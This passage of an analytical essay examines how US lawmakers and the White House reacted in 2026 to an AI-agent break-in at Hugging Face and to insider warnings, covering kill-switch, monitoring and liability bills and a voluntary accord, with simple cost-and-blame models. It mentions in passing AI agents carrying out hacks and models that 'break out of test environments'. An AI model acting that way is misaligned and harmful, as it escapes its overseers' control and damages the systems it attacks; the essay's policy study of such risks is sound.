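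The Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The draft is dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, though the sponsors later cited the break-in as an example of the danger (Virtualization Review, 2026). In August, Lieu argued that further hacks by AI agents made it urgent to pass the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

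The break-in therefore gave these politicians a better argument for the AI regulation they already wanted. This is some evidence that politicians act before an incident, at least as far as writing bills, which is very easy for them.

### Warnings moved Congress more than the break-in

Congress was busier in September than in the weeks after the disclosure. The talks between Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were largely a response to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, according to people familiar with the talks in Semafor's reporting, cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

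Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, likewise dates several new efforts to the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, responds directly to a July statement by more than 1,300 AI company employees. It would have a federal testing body track how far AI systems can develop their successors.

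A warning from insiders thus seems to have prompted more activity than an incident that hurt almost no one. Their effects are hard to separate, though, because new details of the break-in also came out in September and Coxon's warning made those details more alarming. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal cited the incidents when they pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their bill, writing that recent hacks had "removed lingering doubts" about how much damage AI agents could do.

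None of this produced a federal law before the election. Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could "self-police", and the House left for a six-week recess. President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that no bill had enough support and that Republican senators had not discussed AI regulation in depth at that day's policy lunch.

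Two weeks later, Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that no committee would act before the election. Cruz said any committee session on the bill would have to wait until the weeks between the election and the new Congress. One dispute was over state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding them with a weak federal standard.

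In the formula's terms, Johnson and Trump thought c was high, because a rule might slow American companies in a race with China, and saw little risk of blame. But Trump may have increased his own B. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" power over the companies. If a serious incident happens before he leaves office, the first claim makes him personally responsible and the second makes it harder for him to say he lacked the authority to stop it.

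On 9 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of frontier models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Their main provisions have deadlines in 2028 and 2029. LaCasse notes that neither contains the off-switch requirement of SB 1047, the stricter bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier. Newsom could therefore have signed both even if the break-in had not changed his mind.

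### A visible response

The White House answered the September warnings with an executive order and an accord on 29 September. According to Franzen (2026) in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, the order told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and the accord relied on companies' own safeguards, outside audits and board oversight. The accord left room for later legislation but created no regulator.

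On 3 December the administration's task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also accepted January dates for control standards and board reviews.

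Bueno de Mesquita's model suggests that a government under pressure will favor measures voters can see, such as deadlines. The audits might still work, but the accord is nonbinding, so an auditor who finds a dangerous model can report it only to people who are free to release it. For an incumbent, both c and B' are low under this arrangement. The government can take credit for the accord, and if it fails, the companies are the obvious ones to blame because they signed it.

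### Stricter bills after the election

The proposals of November and December go further than those of July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Unlike the original FRONTIER Act, none would override stronger state laws.

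The bills differ most in who does the testing. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, while the other two rely on independent organisations. MONITOR would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and could limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities.

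Two of the three sponsors cited incidents in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments", and Don Beyer mentioned recent incidents alongside experts' warnings. Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three, mentioned neither incidents nor warnings and argued that companies should show they had done their homework. Schiff had already called rogue AI agents an early sign of the threat in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

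The election probably helped make the bills stricter, even though hardly anyone in Cygnal's poll said AI had driven their vote. Democrats had needed Republican support to pass a bill in either chamber, and one of the conditions was overriding state laws. They will control both chambers from January. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the first FRONTIER Act with Democrat Lori Trahan, is not a sponsor of the revised version, though Trahan has said they are still talking. Democrats proposed further measures in the autumn, including a House draft that would make it easier for victims to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

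But a Democratic Congress still needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. If Trump vetoed one of these bills and a serious incident followed, Republicans would be in the last row of the first table, where the electoral reason to have acted is largest. That prospect might persuade some Republicans to support a bill, but it might equally persuade some Democrats that a vetoed bill would help them more in the 2028 election than a weak compromise.

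A delay before a law takes effect weakens politicians' reason to pass it, even if the law is good. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the main rules would apply from July 2028, four months before the presidential election. If we ignore the emergency power and spread the risk in the basic case evenly over the 22 months before that election, the Act would cut the chance of an incident only from 10 per cent to about 9.3 per cent. The largest loss a politician would accept to pass it falls from 0.22 points to about 0.12, and three-quarters of that comes from milder blame if an incident happens.

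### Fading attention and overreaction

Politicians who plan to regulate after an incident may not have long to do it. Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public attention to a problem follows a cycle. People discover the problem with alarm and expect a quick solution, then lose interest when they learn what a solution would require of them. The Senate talks followed a similar course. On 10 September people close to the talks said a bill could appear within a week, but by 29 September the talks had stalled.

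But attention returned, and the strongest bills came more than four months after the break-in. AI may not follow Downs's cycle as closely as pollution did, because new models and new incidents keep restarting the cycle. The persistence of a few legislators also matters. Trahan, Lieu and Hawley had bills before September and still had them afterwards.

Solender lists laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that Congress passed after the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and treats crises as the usual reason the parties cooperate. The gun law is the clearest example because it passed a month after a school shooting in Texas, while the other laws had many causes. The list leaves out crises that led to no law, so it cannot show how often a crisis leads to one.

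Haste can produce a bad law. In 1991, after a series of dog attacks, the British government rushed through the Dangerous Dogs Act, which banned four types of dog. Hospital admissions for dog bites in England more than doubled between 1998 and 2018. The ban may have prevented some attacks, but it covered only the types of dog that had made headlines, and most bites came from other types.

A national halt to building data centers could be a similar mistake if it were meant to prevent incidents like the break-in, since a company could go on testing dangerous models in the data centers it already has. Mathis (2026) reports in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* that Hawley backed a halt a week after the election. Such a halt might still be a reasonable response to voters' complaints about electricity prices.

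It is harder to say when a strict rule on the models themselves would be an overreaction. Suppose a rule costs the economy $10 billion and lowers the chance of a serious incident by 4 percentage points. If the incident would do $100 billion of damage, the rule saves $4 billion on average and is not worth it. If the incident would do $1 trillion of damage, the rule saves $40 billion on average and is worth it. Nobody can estimate the damage confidently, so people who agree about the rule's effect can still disagree about whether it goes too far.

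### When acting early could win votes

The formula treats c as a cost, but a popular rule could gain votes on the day it passes. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, a majority that must have included supporters of both parties. Seventy-four per cent did not trust the leaders of AI companies, so many would probably not accept Johnson's view that the companies can police themselves.

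A politician also has to consider how much people care. Suppose that 80 voters in 100 want a testing rule and 20 oppose it. If 1 per cent of supporters and 5 per cent of opponents would change their vote over it, the rule gains 0.8 votes and loses 1, so c is 0.2, just below the 0.22 that a politician would accept in the basic case. If 2 per cent of supporters would change their vote, the rule gains 1.6 votes and loses 1, and the politician should pass it even if no incident ever happens.

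The main effect of an incident may be to raise that 1 per cent to 2. This would explain why politicians can reject a rule in June and back it in September, even if the share of people who want it hasn't changed. It also suggests campaigners could get a rule passed without an incident if they could make supporters care slightly more.

Competition between the parties can have the same effect. Hashim and colleagues describe articles by two members of Congress about the 2028 election. Trahan argued that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver guardrails, and Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, argued that his party needed to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Neither party had a clear lead on AI in September, so the one that acts first might gain one. Once both parties promise similar rules, though, voters have less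 reason to prefer one over the other on AI, and an incumbent has less to fear from an opponent's better record.

The EU adopted its AI Act and California adopted SB 53 before any AI incident of the kind they most feared. Keeping these laws strict has proved harder than passing them. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems, and SB 53's thresholds were too high to cover the break-in.

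### When companies ask for rules

Regulation should be easier to pass when the industry wants it, because politicians who support it risk losing less money and facing fewer attack advertisements. On 9 September OpenAI urged congressional offices to "act now" on AI safety legislation, LaCasse reports, citing Punchbowl News. Schiff welcomed the companies' calls and wanted the law to require independent monitors inside AI companies.

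Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more detailed proposal in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments and tests by outsiders, place evaluators in the companies, and let the government stop dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that an industry has shaped the rules to serve itself, often by making them too expensive for smaller rivals.

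A company can have selfish reasons to want a rule that also serves the public. Suppose each of five developers could spend $1 billion on safeguards that lower the chance of a serious incident anywhere in the industry by 2 percentage points. An incident would cost every developer $20 billion in lost customers and new restrictions. A developer acting alone would spend $1 billion to reduce its own expected losses by only $0.4 billion. If a law makes all five act, the chance falls by 10 points and each developer's expected losses fall by $2 billion. Each developer therefore has a financial reason to ask for the law, but not to act without it.

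The charge of regulatory capture is strongest where a rule has fixed costs that only large firms can afford. The July version of the FRONTIER Act tied its requirements to a developer's size and research spending so that start-ups would escape the heaviest ones. A waiting period like the one Amodei proposed would also slow the leading companies more than those behind them. But a single national standard that overrides stricter state laws is valuable to every large developer, and the first FRONTIER Act offered one.

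Companies had a more direct influence on the voluntary accord than on any of the bills. Franzen cites Semafor's report that Zuckerberg circulated the language that became the accord's text. He also notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to a pro-Trump fundraising group in 2025. The donation does not prove that Brockman got anything in return. But a voter who knows both facts has the suspicion that Gailmard and Patty describe, and may distrust a reasonable safety measure because of who wrote it.

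This gives politicians a reason to include something the companies dislike. Liability for harm to third parties is a good candidate, since a developer cannot easily pass it on to a smaller rival, and it was part of what 64 per cent of Britons wanted after the break-ins. It would also keep some of the blame on the developer after an incident, so a government would be less afraid to accept the rest.
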